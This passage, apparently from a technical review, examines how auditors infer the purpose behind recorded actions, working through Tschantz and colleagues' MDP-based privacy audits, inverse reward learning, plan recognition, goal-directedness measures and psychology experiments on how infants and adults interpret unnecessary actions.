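The 2011 algorithm has a more serious fault. Tschantz and colleagues gave a large penalty to every action that departed from the record, solved the model again and compared the state values before and after. As printed, the algorithm reports no violation if any one state's value is unchanged, when it should require every state's value to be unchanged. The paper's own example is a physician who sends needlessly from s2. His record does not include s5, so the value of s5 is 12 both times and the algorithm misses the violation. The 2012 version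 avoids this problem by comparing Q* with V* at each recorded step.

### Actions worth exactly zero

Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that their program can't apply the third check to the endless sender. It uses value iteration, which starts from a guess at each state's value and improves it until the changes fall below a threshold ε. The true value then lies within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the estimate. With γ = 0.9, that margin is 18ε.

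To avoid false accusations, the program rejects an action only if its verdict would hold anywhere within the margin. Suppose ε is 0.01, so the margin is 0.18, and the estimates happen to be exact:

- Sending from s2 is worth at most 0.9 · 12.18 = 10.96, and the best action there is worth at least 11.82. The program rejects the sending.
- Sending from s6 is worth at most 0.9 · 0.18 = 0.16. This is above 0, so the program can't call it redundant.

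A smaller ε reduces the second figure but never to 0. The audit therefore misses an agent that never stops sending, while an agent that sends once and then stops fails the first check.

Exact methods exist, including one based on linear programming. The authors chose value iteration because it tends to work well in practice, although their unoptimised program was slow. In their model of a physician with access to stored records, one audit took between 1.3 and 27 seconds with 64 states, and between 4 and 70 minutes with 625 states.

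When no reward is negative, the auditor can instead search the model for reachable rewards, in three steps:

1. Mark every state that has an action with a positive reward.
2. Mark every state from which some action might lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

V* is above 0 in the marked states and 0 in the others. In the physician's model, the first step marks s2, s3 and s5. The second adds s1, which can lead to s2, and s4, which can lead to s5. State s6 leads only to itself and stays unmarked, so any action there except stop is redundant. The search needs to look at each possible transition only once, so it is no slower than a single round of value iteration.

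The shortcut can fail when some rewards are negative. If the agent can earn a reward of 5 only by first taking a reward of −10, the search marks the state even though the agent does best to stop there. The auditor then has to use exact arithmetic.

### The physician's profit motive

To show that a record can be inconclusive, Tschantz and colleagues use the physician who takes an X-ray, needs outside help, sends the record to his own practice, makes the diagnosis and stops. His actions pass the test for the purpose of treatment. They claim that his actions would also pass for profit, with a reward of 9 for sending the record from state s2 or s4 and 0 for everything else. On their account, even his full strategy, which is the efficient one, serves both purposes.

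Neither claim holds in their model. The efficient physician diagnoses in s2, which earns no profit, when he could have earned 9 by sending the record. From s1, his strategy earns an expected profit of 0.81, compared with 8.1 for one that always sends, so it is not optimal for profit.

The record itself fares a little better, because this patient never passed through s2:

| Step | Q* for profit | V* for profit | Verdict |
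|---|---|---|---|
| take the X-ray in s1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | passes |
| send from s4 | 9 | 9 | passes |
| diagnose in s5 | 0 | 0 | redundant |
| stop in s6 | 0 | 0 | passes |

A planner who cared only about profit would stop once the physician has his fee, so the diagnosis is a trailing action for profit, just as the endless sending is for treatment. By Lemma 3, the record therefore fails the audit.

Their program would not have revealed the mistake, because it can't detect a Q* of exactly 0. It would have classified the record as inconclusive, as they did.

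Moving the fee fixes the example. Suppose the practice gets its 9 only when a diagnosis follows the sending, so the reward is for diagnosing in s3 or s5. Diagnosing in s5 is then worth 9, sending from s4 is worth 6.48, and taking the X-ray is worth 7.14. Each is the best action available and is worth more than 0, so the record is consistent with seeking profit as well as with treatment.

The efficient strategy still fails the audit for profit, because sending from s2 is worth 8.1 and diagnosing there earns nothing. It would pass only if the physician also received at least 8.1 for the diagnoses he made himself.

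With this change, the authors' conclusion holds. A physician who needed outside help but referred the patient to his own practice for the money has what they call tenable deniability, and no analysis of the record can expose him. In 2011 Tschantz and colleagues argued that such cases justify rules against conflicts of interest. A hospital can forbid physicians from referring patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion first, without having to find out why a physician made a referral.

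### Exclusivity rules and prohibitive rules

The mistake in the profit example matters most for prohibitive rules. If the physician may send medical records only for treatment, a log of his actions that fails the treatment test shows a breach. But when a rule forbids him to send them for profit, Tschantz and colleagues treat a log that fails the profit test as proof that he complied.

The test does not support the second inference. Failing it shows that the physician was not planning only for profit. A prohibitive rule forbids him to plan for profit at all, so a physician who wants both money and a healthy patient can fail the test and still break the rule.

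The non-redundancy requirement makes this worse, because it shrinks the set of acceptable records. More records then fall outside it, which means more breaches found under exclusivity rules but more people cleared under prohibitive ones. With the authors' original fee of 9 for each sending, the results are:

| Record | Treatment, all three checks | Profit, checks 1 and 2 only | Profit, all three checks |
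|---|---|---|---|
| take, diagnose, stop | passes | fails | fails |
| take, send from s4, diagnose, stop | passes | passes | fails |
| take, send from s2, diagnose, stop | fails | passes | fails |

The full test rules out a profit motive for all three physicians, including the one who sent a record to his own practice for no medical reason and collected 9. It rules out a profit motive for anyone who makes a diagnosis, because diagnosing never adds to profit in this model.

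The third physician could easily have mixed motives. Suppose he adds the rewards for treatment to w times the rewards for profit. In s2, diagnosing is then worth 12 to him and sending first is worth 9w + 10.8. He sends first whenever w is above about 0.13, so even a modest interest in money is enough to change his choice.

Tschantz and colleagues suggest that an auditor enforcing a prohibitive rule should concentrate on records that fit the forbidden purpose and no allowed one. This is sensible because it excludes physicians whose actions can be explained by treatment. But if the auditor applies the full test to both treatment and profit, none of the three records qualifies. Only the third qualifies if the auditor keeps the full test for treatment but applies just the first two checks for profit.

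Another remedy is to apply the second and third checks only to the actions that the rule governs. The rule here is about sending records, so it makes no difference whether the diagnosis was for profit. Sending from s2 or s4 is worth 9 and is the best action for profit, so the auditor can't clear either physician. When the purpose is treatment, the auditor can still reject sending from s2 and from s6.

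An exclusivity rule may also allow several purposes. Sending a finished record to an insurer is a trailing action for treatment, but HIPAA also allows disclosures for billing. An auditor who tested the action only against treatment would wrongly report a breach.

### Using information for a forbidden purpose

In 2013 Tschantz and colleagues extended the audit to rules about using information, which are harder to enforce because nobody can see a person use what they know. In their example, an advertising network has promised not to use a visitor's gender for marketing, but it may still have to open a database record that contains it.

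Their solution is to work out what the network would do if it could not tell men from women. The auditor merges all the observations that differ only in gender and solves the model again. If visitors are equally likely to be men or women, an ad aimed at either gender earns an average of 6, and the neutral ad earns 7. Looking up the record first is worth only 0.9 · 7 = 6.3. The network should therefore show everyone the neutral ad at once, and a network that shows men and women different ads fails the audit.

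Compliance can be defined in two ways. Under the cognitive definition, the network must actually plan as if it did not know the gender. Under the behaviorist definition, which is the only one an auditor can check, the network's actions need only match such a plan.

When several strategies are optimal, each record of actions can pass an audit against the stated purpose even if the agent's choices depend on information the purpose doesn't require. Suppose an ad network must look up each visitor's profile before it shows an ad, and the neutral ad comes in two equally good versions. The network shows the first version to women and the second to men. The actions recorded for each visitor match an optimal plan that ignores gender, so each record passes. But anyone who sees the ad and knows which version goes to which gender can tell the visitor's gender.

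Non-redundancy doesn't help here, because showing an ad is useful and the network has to pick one version. As Tschantz and colleagues point out, the choice adds nothing to the marketing reward, so the network is using the information for some other purpose. Their suggested remedies include giving the model a single best plan and making the network commit to one before it sees the data. An auditor can also compare the records of a hundred visitors, which might show that the choice of ad follows gender even if no single record shows anything wrong.

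### More than one purpose

Everybody pursues several purposes in a day. In the simplest case, which Tschantz and colleagues discussed in 2011, a physician takes a coffee break between the X-ray and the diagnosis. The break is unrelated to the privacy policy and doesn't affect the quality of the diagnosis, so the auditor can ignore it.

However, the auditor has to remove the break before running the test. If the break counted as a step in s2, it would delay a diagnosis worth 12 and reduce the total value by 1.2. The physician would also have taken two different actions in s2, so he would fail the first check as well as the second.

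In other cases, an action for one purpose leads to an action for another. Yahoo had promised not to contact children for marketing. Tschantz and colleagues imagine that Yahoo renames games.yahoo.com to fun.yahoo.com because the new name is easier to market, then tells all its users, including children, to update their bookmarks. Tschantz and colleagues don't consider this message to be for marketing, even though marketing led to it.

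They follow the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes planning as a series of steps where earlier decisions limit later ones. Yahoo decided to rename the site for marketing purposes. After that decision, saying nothing would have left users with broken bookmarks, so Yahoo planned the message for customer service. An action's purpose is the one the agent considered at the step where it planned that action. Purposes from earlier steps only help to explain the situation the agent was in.

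This works if the steps are separate. A company that renamed its site to have an excuse to write to children would have planned both actions for marketing, and its record could look the same.

The hardest case is a single plan that serves two purposes. A man in Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington. He has time to drive to one of them, but he can attend both only if he flies to both. Driving to an event earns 2, flying to it earns 1 because it costs more, and missing it earns 0. He flies to both and asks the conference to pay for his flight to Washington.

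The usual way to combine two purposes is to add their rewards, weighted by importance, here b for business and l for the lecture. With these numbers, he won't fly whatever the weights are. Flying to both is worth less than b + l, because the second trip comes a step later and is discounted. Driving to the more important event is worth twice the larger weight, which is at least b + l. If driving earned 1.5 instead of 2, he would fly under some weights. With b = l = 1 and γ = 0.9, for example, flying to both would be worth 1.9 and driving to one would be worth 1.5.

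Even so, the flights don't fit either purpose alone. If he cared only about the lecture, he would have driven to Washington, so an auditor for the conference could refuse to pay for that flight. His employer has even less reason to pay for it. A prohibitive rule would have the opposite result. The flight to Washington fails the test for the lecture, so the auditor would conclude that the flight had nothing to do with the lecture.

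Tschantz and colleagues consider a counterfactual test, under which an action is for a purpose if the person would not have taken it without that purpose. The traveler would not have flown anywhere if he had cared about only one event, so under this test each flight is for both events. The conference would then have to pay for his flight to New York as well, which seems wrong. Planning for one event at a time also fails, because if he considers New York first, he decides to drive there and then has to decline the lecture.

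They suggest that the flight to Washington was for the lecture, on the condition that it did not stop him from attending the meeting. They leave this idea informal, but for this example the non-redundant MDP can express it. The auditor removes both driving actions, since driving to either event would make him miss the other, and then tests each flight for each purpose:

- For the lecture, flying to Washington is optimal. If he flies on to New York afterwards, that flight is a trailing action. If he flies to New York first, it delays the lecture.
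- For the meeting, the results are reversed.

The conference pays for Washington and the employer for New York, as most people would expect. But the auditor has to know that the other commitment was real, because a traveller who preferred flying could invent one.

### People who plan imperfectly

All these tests assume that the physician finds the best plan, and people often don't. Tschantz and colleagues accept this and mention Herbert Simon's proposal to model people as having limited information and reasoning ability, but note that no complete theory of this kind exists. A better model of human planning might also be too complicated to be worth using.

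Under an exclusivity rule, the auditor will investigate some physicians who planned honestly but badly. The paper describes this as an advantage because the investigation shows where a physician could plan better. Under a prohibitive rule, the auditor will miss people who pursue the forbidden purpose badly. To address this, the paper suggests looking more closely at anyone whose actions fit no allowed purpose but serve the forbidden one to some degree.

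The first reply works only if failing the test leads to an investigation. In the 2012 paper, the auditor goes further and concludes that a physician who fails has violated the rule. By 2013 Tschantz and colleagues were more careful, listing four explanations for a failed audit: the agent had another purpose, used forbidden information, had a different model of the situation or made a planning mistake. They write that all four deserve further investigation.

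The third explanation can reverse a verdict. Suppose the practice's test has failed, and the physician believes that each repeat has a 1% chance of success. Sending the record again then has a value of about 0.99 to him, and stopping has a value of 0. In the auditor's model, the chance of success is 0, so the auditor rejects the action that is best under the physician's model. If auditors can demand the physician's model, Tschantz and colleagues suggest using it to check whether his actions are consistent with his account.

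Accepting any action whose Q* is within some tolerance of V* would allow for mistakes, but it could also allow needless transfers of the record, because the model measures a mistake only by how much it harms treatment. In s2, a physician loses 1.2 by wasting a step and the same amount by needlessly sending the record to his own practice, so any tolerance that accepts the first action also accepts the second.

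A tolerance does not change the audit's result for trailing actions, because their shortfall is already 0. The assumption of perfect planning is also weakest for these actions. A physician who delays diagnoses gets worse results and so has a reason to improve, but one who absent-mindedly resends finished records gets the same results as a colleague who stops, so he has no treatment-related reason to break the habit.

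## Inferring a purpose by probability and by reward learning

An audit either rejects the physician's record or fails to reject it. Bayes' rule gives a graded answer, such as how much five pointless sendings should raise an observer's suspicion of another motive. The observer multiplies the prior odds of one purpose over another by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the recorded actions under the first purpose divided by their probability under the second.

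When several actions tie, optimality does not determine these probabilities, because the agent can take any of the tied actions and still be optimal. The observer must therefore assume how the agent breaks ties, and for trailing actions the answer depends almost entirely on that assumption. The calculations and examples in this section are original unless a source is named.

### How much evidence a trailing action provides

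In s6 the physician can take an X-ray, diagnose, send or stop. If the purpose is treatment, each action has a Q* of 0. Suppose that a rival purpose gives a reward of 1 each time he sends from s6 and no other reward. With γ = 0.9, sending then has a Q* of 10, because he can keep sending forever. Each of the other three actions delays sending by one step and has a Q* of 9.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe Boltzmann rationality as one of the most common models of how behaviour depends on rewards. The agent chooses afresh at every step and takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ*). A higher β means that it picks the better action more reliably. With β = 2, a physician who wants only to treat sends from s6 with probability 0.25, and one with the rival purpose sends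 with probability

e² / (e² + 3) = 0.71

Each sending therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by 2.845, and five sendings multiply them by about 186.

Other ways of choosing give very different ratios in favour of the rival:

| How the agent chooses | 1 send | 5 sends | 10 sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afresh each time, in proportion to exp(2Q*) | 2.8 | 186 | about 35,000 |
| Optimally, breaking ties at random each time | 4 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
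| Optimally, breaking each tie once and keeping to it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Optimally and never redundantly | treatment excluded | treatment excluded | treatment excluded |

If the odds against the rival purpose start at 100 to 1, its probability after five sendings is 65% under the first row's assumption and 4% under the third's.

The third row fits the theory best, because a strategy assigns one action to each state. Once a physician has settled on sending in s6, watching him repeat it provides no further evidence. Even a modest chance that he works this way limits what repetition can show. If the observer assigns a 10% probability to this and 90% to random tie-breaking at each step, the ratio favouring a rival who always sends is about 39 to 1 after five sendings and can never exceed 40 to 1.

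The last row has the opposite problem. If an observer gives sending a probability of 0 under treatment, a single sending rules treatment out, whatever else the physician does. A softer version might allow that 1 in 50 physicians who care only about treatment habitually resends finished records. The ratio is then 50 to 1, again no matter how often he sends.

With the Boltzmann model, the result also depends on details that seem unimportant. If the model includes only sending and stopping in s6, five sendings favour the rival purpose by 17 to 1 instead of 186 to 1, although the two omitted actions do nothing there. If the model includes all four actions but the rival purpose gives a reward of 0.1 per sending instead of 1, the ratio falls to about 2 to 1.

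Whether the agent sends needlessly before the diagnosis depends less on how it breaks ties. Sending in s2 costs 1.2, so an optimal physician who plans for treatment never does it there, and a Boltzmann physician with the same goal does it with probability 0.07, compared with 0.25 in s6.

### The reward that explains everything

So far the observer has compared two purposes chosen in advance. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program instead searches for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* credits this formulation to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterises all the reward functions for which a given strategy is optimal and derives three algorithms for finding one.

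A reward of zero everywhere always belongs to that set. Every strategy is then worth 0, so all of them are optimal, including the observed one. Under this reward, every state is like the physician's s6. In his lecture slides, Mario Martin calls the problem ill-posed for this reason and suggests choosing a reward function that makes the gap between the best and second-best actions as large as possible.

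That rule settles what the endless sender wants, but only by assumption. If the reward is for treatment alone, the gap in s6 is 0. Adding a reward of 1 for each time he sends the records there raises it to 1. It also raises the gap in s2 from 1.2 to 2.1, because the diagnosis now leads to a state worth 10. The learner therefore infers that he values sending the records. If a physician instead stops in s6, and the reward for stopping is fixed at 0, the learner can widen the gap there only by giving the other actions negative rewards. It then infers that he dislikes resending records, although he may be indifferent to it.

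Non-redundancy deals with the zero reward more directly. If all rewards are 0, V* is 0 in every state. Tschantz and colleagues require every action except stop to have a Q* above 0, so the only strategy that passes is to stop in every state. An agent that does anything else must be planning for something, meaning that it can reach a positive reward.

The condition is more specific for the endless sender. State s6 leads only to itself, so the reward for sending there must be above 0 and at least as high as the reward for any other action in s6. This identifies which action he must value but not how much, since a reward of 0.001 explains his behaviour as well as 1,000 would. He may also value treatment. If the reward is 12 for each diagnosis and 0.001 for each later sending, the trailing strategy is his only optimal one, so we can infer from the record only that treatment is not his sole purpose.

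Excluding zero still allows rewards close to it. Suppose every action except stop earns 0.001 in every state. With γ = 0.9, any strategy that never stops has a value of 0.01, the maximum, and all its actions have a Q* above 0. Every strategy that never stops then meets the non-redundant criterion.

An observer can also justify any other strategy by designing a reward function to fit it. For example, the reward could be 0 for stopping, 1 for any other action that the strategy takes, and −10 for any other action that it does not take. With γ = 0.9, the strategy is then the only optimal one, and it passes the test for redundancy. Non-redundancy therefore constrains an observer only if something else limits which reward functions count as purposes. An auditor has such a limit, because the rules specify the purposes.

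### Rewards that behaviour cannot distinguish

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses this ambiguity in general. It treats a source of evidence as a function that takes the true reward function and returns data, such as a strategy. If two reward functions yield the same data, no amount of data from that source can distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless when both lead to the same answer to the observer's question.

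Seeing the physician follow one optimal strategy does not show whether he gains anything by sending from s6, since he might send while indifferent. Enough choices by a Boltzmann physician would show this. If he takes all four actions equally often, they are equally valuable to him, and the observer can tell this without knowing β. The observer could also ask him to compare whole courses of events, another source of information that Skalse and colleagues analyse. A physician who cares only about treatment would be indifferent between a case that ends with the diagnosis and one that continues with a sending, while a physician with the rival purpose would prefer the second.

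Skalse and colleagues allow for terminal states, which the agent can never leave and in which every action earns a reward of 0. State s6 is terminal if the purpose is treatment, but not if the physician is paid for sending from it. Labeling s6 as terminal in a learning program therefore rules out payment as the purpose before the observer has any evidence.

The stop action removes the ambiguity caused by potential-based shaping, which Skalse and colleagues study. They require the potential Φ to be 0 in terminal states. Since stop leaves the agent in s, shaping would change the reward for stop by γ · Φ(s) − Φ(s). If stop must earn 0 in every state, Φ must be 0 in every state, so no shaping is possible.

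Rewards that depend on the next state create another ambiguity, because only their average over the possible next states affects the physician's choice. Suppose his practice pays him 2 each time its test works and charges him 8 each time it fails. The test works four times in five, so his average gain is 0.8 · 2 − 0.2 · 8 = 0. An observer who saw only his choices could not distinguish him from a physician with no financial stake.

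Skalse and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced the ambiguity. In the physician's case, we can compare a quiet day with a busy one, when he can call in another patient from s6 and each needless sending delays treatment. On the busy day he will stop resending if he wants only to treat, and continue if he cares only about sending. But a physician who gains 0.001 from each sending will also stop, so his behaviour on a busy day reveals only motives strong enough to compete with treatment.

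An action can also look redundant because the agent has changed its mind. Skalse and Abate study agents that discount hyperbolically, weighting a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt). They cite extensive evidence from the behavioural sciences that this describes people better than a constant discount factor does. In their example, with k = 1, a person can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefit (30). At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so he buys the membership. Once he has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so he goes home without exercising.

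If the membership were free, signing up would be a costless action that led to nothing. An observer who assumed a constant discount factor might look for a hidden purpose, although the member had signed up to exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, observing an agent whose discount factor is not constant does not reveal enough about its rewards to identify its best strategy.

### What a strategy reveals about the agent's surroundings

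An observer who already knows the purpose can learn about the environment from a strategy. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. If the environment has n states and m actions, and the observer regards all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, learning which strategy is optimal gives the observer exactly n · log₂ m bits of information, or 12 bits for six states and four actions.

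The proof requires almost every environment to have a single optimal strategy. Harwood and colleagues show that the difference in value between two strategies is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is either 0 everywhere or 0 only on a set of environments with a total probability of 0. They rule out the first possibility by constructing an environment in which the two strategies differ in value.

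The figure of 12 bits does not apply to the physician, for two reasons. First, his hospital belongs to the exceptional set. In an environment chosen at random, sending and stopping in s6 would lead to other states with slightly different probabilities, which would break the tie. In the hospital, stopping always leaves the state unchanged, and an observer who starts with the assumption made by Harwood and colleagues gives such environments a probability of 0. Second, Harwood and colleagues let rewards depend only on the state and leave rewards that depend on actions to future work, whereas the physician earns his reward for the act of diagnosing.

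Ties between actions reduce what an observer can learn from an agent's choice. Suppose the practice's test has failed, and the physician knows whether sending the record again could still produce a diagnosis. The observer thinks there is a 10% chance that it could. If the physician tosses a coin to decide whether to resend when resending is useless, an observer who sees him resend raises that probability to 18%. On average, the observer learns 0.09 bits from his choice. If the physician never acts redundantly, an observer who sees him resend is certain that it could work, and learns 0.47 bits on average from his choice.

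### Recognising a goal from the cost of a plan

Research on goal recognition starts from planning problems without chance, in which the agent looks for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) keep a possible goal if at least one lowest-cost plan for it includes the observed actions in the order they were observed. They test this by checking whether the lowest cost of reaching the goal stays the same when the plan must include those actions in that order.

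In one example, a person is stacking six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". An observer sees the person lift T off A, lift R off E and pick up T again. The minimum plan cost for each word is 14. A plan that includes the observed moves can have this cost only if the word is "tray", so the method rules out the other two words.

Ramírez and Geffner give each action a cost of 1 unless they state otherwise, but their definition also allows a cost of 0. Suppose everyone knows that the patient's X-ray will be enough to diagnose the patient. The lowest-cost plan is to take the X-ray and diagnose, with a total cost of 2. If the observer sees the physician send the record and sending has a cost of 1, the lowest-cost plan that matches the observations has a cost of 3, so the method rules out diagnosis as the physician's goal. If sending has a cost of 0, diagnosis remains a possible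 goal however often he sends the record.

A free action can still rule out a goal if it interferes with reaching it. In s6, sending interferes with nothing.

This first method only keeps or removes goals. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, assigned probabilities instead, partly to allow for agents that do not plan perfectly. For observations O and a goal G,

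P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−β · (c(G, O) − c(G, not O)))

Here c(G, O) is the minimum cost of a plan for G that includes the observed actions, and c(G, not O) is the minimum cost of a plan for G that does not. If every plan for G includes the observed actions, P(O | G) is 1.

Suppose the rival goal is for the practice to receive as many copies of the record as the physician was seen to send. That goal is impossible without the sendings, so it predicts them with certainty. With β = 1, the ratios in favour of the rival over diagnosis are:

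| Cost of each sending | 1 send | 5 sends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 149 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |

When sending has zero cost, the two costs in the formula are equal for diagnosis, so the method gives the sendings a probability of ½. It gives five sendings the same probability as one because it treats the observed actions as a single event that either fits the plan or does not.

Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that their formula does not add up the probabilities of different plans for the same goal. If four plans cost the same and only one contains the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of ½, although adding up the plans would give ¼. This addition would not work with free trailing actions. The physician could diagnose and then send one or more times, always at the same total cost, so there would be infinitely many equally probable plans, and their probabilities could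 not add up to 1.

This difficulty does not arise in the published tests, which covered six types of problem, because every action in them costs 1. When the program was given all the agent's actions and calculated the costs exactly, the true goal was always among those it ranked most likely. Geffner's seminar slides, *Planning and Plan Recognition* (2011), contrast models that minimise the cost of reaching a goal with discounted-reward models, in which rewards may be 0 and no goal is necessary. Moving goal recognition to the second kind of model therefore means choosing how to treat costless actions.

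### Measuring whether behaviour has a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask to what extent a system pursues a given goal at all. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their score measures how much it helps:

1. For each level of success that an agent could have at the goal, find the most random strategy that achieves it.
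2. Choose the one of these strategies that best predicts the observed behaviour. Its accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability that it gave to the action taken, summed over all decisions.
3. Subtract the accuracy of guessing every action at random.

In their example, a mouse can move towards a piece of cheese or away from it. If it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an accuracy of −0.50 and a random guess has −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69.

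In an MDP, the predicting strategies give each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q also includes the value of acting randomly later. In s6 all four actions have the same Q for treatment, so every predicting strategy gives each one a probability of ¼, the same as a random guess, and the physician's action there adds nothing to his score.

The efficient and trailing strategies therefore score the same for treatment. Suppose the calculation discounts rewards, so that each earlier state has one best action. Both physicians take 2.08 such actions on average, and each action adds ln 4, or 1.39, so each physician scores 2.88. The highest possible score over ten observed decisions is 13.86. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a strategy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal one. The efficient physician treats his patient as well as possible, but he scores far below the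 maximum because most of the ten decisions come after the case has ended.

In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent moving across a grid of 40 squares towards a goal square, while wind sometimes pushed it towards a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, which gave the agent more good strategies, and scored an optimal strategy each time. The strategy's score for the stated goal fell as the goal became easier, because success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. When they searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted its path well.

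Such a search might find the other purpose of the physician who keeps sending, but the result depends on what the goal may refer to. If it may refer only to the six states, the search finds nothing in s6, because all four actions lead back there. If it may refer to the physician's actions, the search can find a purpose in any deterministic strategy. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every such strategy gets the highest possible score for a goal defined by its own actions. The search would therefore find as strong a purpose in a physician who stops in s6 as in one who keeps sending.

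A third option is to include in the state the number of copies sent so far. Each sending from s6 then adds 1.39 to the score for the goal of sending as many copies as possible. Five sendings add 6.93, the natural logarithm of 1,024. The ratio for an agent that breaks ties at random each time is also 1,024, because the score also treats each sending as a separate choice.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and finds that methods that look for goals inside a system have trouble telling what counts as a goal. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. The physician's case supports the narrower claim that his score for treatment is the same whether he sends or stops in s6, while his score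 for any other purpose depends on whether the observer chose to count the copies.

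## How people interpret unnecessary actions

Someone who sees a physician send the same finished record five times has to decide whether the copies mean anything. In formal methods, whoever builds the model makes that choice. Psychologists have tested how people make such judgements without a model.

An observer can read an action that the apparent goal did not require in three main ways:

- The agent had another purpose, such as getting paid or sending a signal.
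- The agent made a mistake or acted out of habit.
- The agent values the action for itself, as a dancer does.

A hidden payment or a fondness for sending would add a reward to the physician's model. Explaining the action as a habit leaves the rewards unchanged but requires dropping the assumption that he plans perfectly. The applications to the physician and the calculations about him in this section are original.

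### Infants and the efficient path

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested whether infants expect an agent to act rationally in pursuit of its goal. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes the experiment and a 1999 follow-up. The infants repeatedly watched an animated ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed two new events, one in which the ball made the same jump and one in which it went straight to its target.

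Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. At 9 and 12 months, they looked longer at the jump than at the straight path, although they had just seen the jump many times and the straight path was new.

For a control group, the obstacle stood behind the ball from the start, so the jump was never necessary. These infants' looking times did not suggest that they saw reaching the other ball as the goal. Needless movement may therefore keep infants from seeing any goal, rather than prompt them to search for a hidden one. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review, reports similar findings at 7 to 12 months. It also describes infants of 6 to 8 months who looked longer at someone needlessly moving objects out of the way than at an arm bending around an obstacle in a way no real arm could.

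*Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) explains such results by a principle of rational action, the assumption that actions achieve goals by the most efficient means available. The principle links an action, its surroundings and its end state, so an observer who knows two of them can infer the third. In another of Csibra's experiments, a large ball chasing a small one came to a gap it could not fit through and took a detour. The infants never saw the large ball catch the small one. When the experimenters widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. Csibra points out that the same logic lets an observer infer an unseen obstacle from a detour. An auditor reasons this way when he asks whether the physician knew something missing from the model.

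To test whether an action is a means to an end, Csibra also asks whether we would expect it if the end did not require it. We would not expect someone to uncork a bottle if all the glasses were already full. This example is close to the physician's situation in s6, but it relies on the reader's intuition. In the jumping-ball experiment, the needless jump came before the ball reached its goal and delayed its arrival. An infant who thought that movement was free but that time mattered would find the jump just as surprising, so the result does not show that infants expect agents to stop once they have nothing left to gain.

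### The naive utility calculus

Adults and older children also weigh effort against benefit when they explain behaviour. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues call this intuitive theory the naive utility calculus. The observer assumes that an agent chooses the action with the highest utility, where

utility = (reward of the resulting state) − (cost of the action)

and works backwards from the choice. If a woman walks past a nearby café to a more distant one, she must prefer the distant one by at least the cost of the extra walk.

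In s6, sending and stopping lead to the same state, so only their costs can differ. If sending takes any effort, the tie disappears and an agent with this utility stops, as it does when a modeler assigns a positive cost to each action. But the cost subtracted in this utility can also be 0. Experiments on movement rarely have to consider that case because walking and jumping always take some effort, whereas resending a record with one click takes almost none.

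An observer can also use the reward the physician gives up to work out how strong a hidden motive must be. Suppose the effort of sending the record lowers his reward by 0.1 each time. If he sends it from s6, the hidden benefit must be at least 0.1. If he sends it from s2 for a benefit available only at that moment, the benefit must be at least 1.3, because he also loses 1.2 by delaying the diagnosis.

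Observers also apply this reasoning to groups. *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions* reports that infants expect two characters to be efficient when they move a ball together. One character pushes the ball through a gap in a wall, and the other takes it to its destination.

A model that assigns rewards only to states of the world cannot represent an action that someone values for itself. To model someone who dances for its own sake, an observer has to assign a reward to the movements or treat the dance as part of the state.

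### When the movement is the goal

In *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) found that adults readily do this. In their first experiment, 128 adults recruited online watched a cartoon character jump and slide left and right. For 26 of them, the scene contained coloured balls and boxes, so the character appeared to be sorting the balls by colour. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty scene.

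Everyone who saw the balls said Tim intended to sort them. Of those who saw the empty scene, 50 said he simply intended to make the movements, and 33 suggested an outside goal, such as looking over something or catching an object above him. Some of these answers required objects that were not in the picture. Others mentioned dancing, exercise or entertainment, and only two participants said he had no intention.

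The participants then judged whether Tim's next movement was what they had expected. Of those who had named only the movements as his goal, 84% answered as if they expected the left-right pattern to continue. Of those who had named only an outside goal, 58% did, which was no different from chance. The answers about his intention therefore reflected a real difference in what people expected.

Asking about Tim's intention might have pushed people to invent one, so in a second experiment Schachner and Carey also asked what Tim was keeping secret. Of 60 participants, 42 said that they did not know or that there was no secret, and none said that the movements were the secret. When a machine moved Tim along the same path while he slept, none of 30 participants said that the movements were his intention, compared with 14 of the 30 who saw him move by himself.

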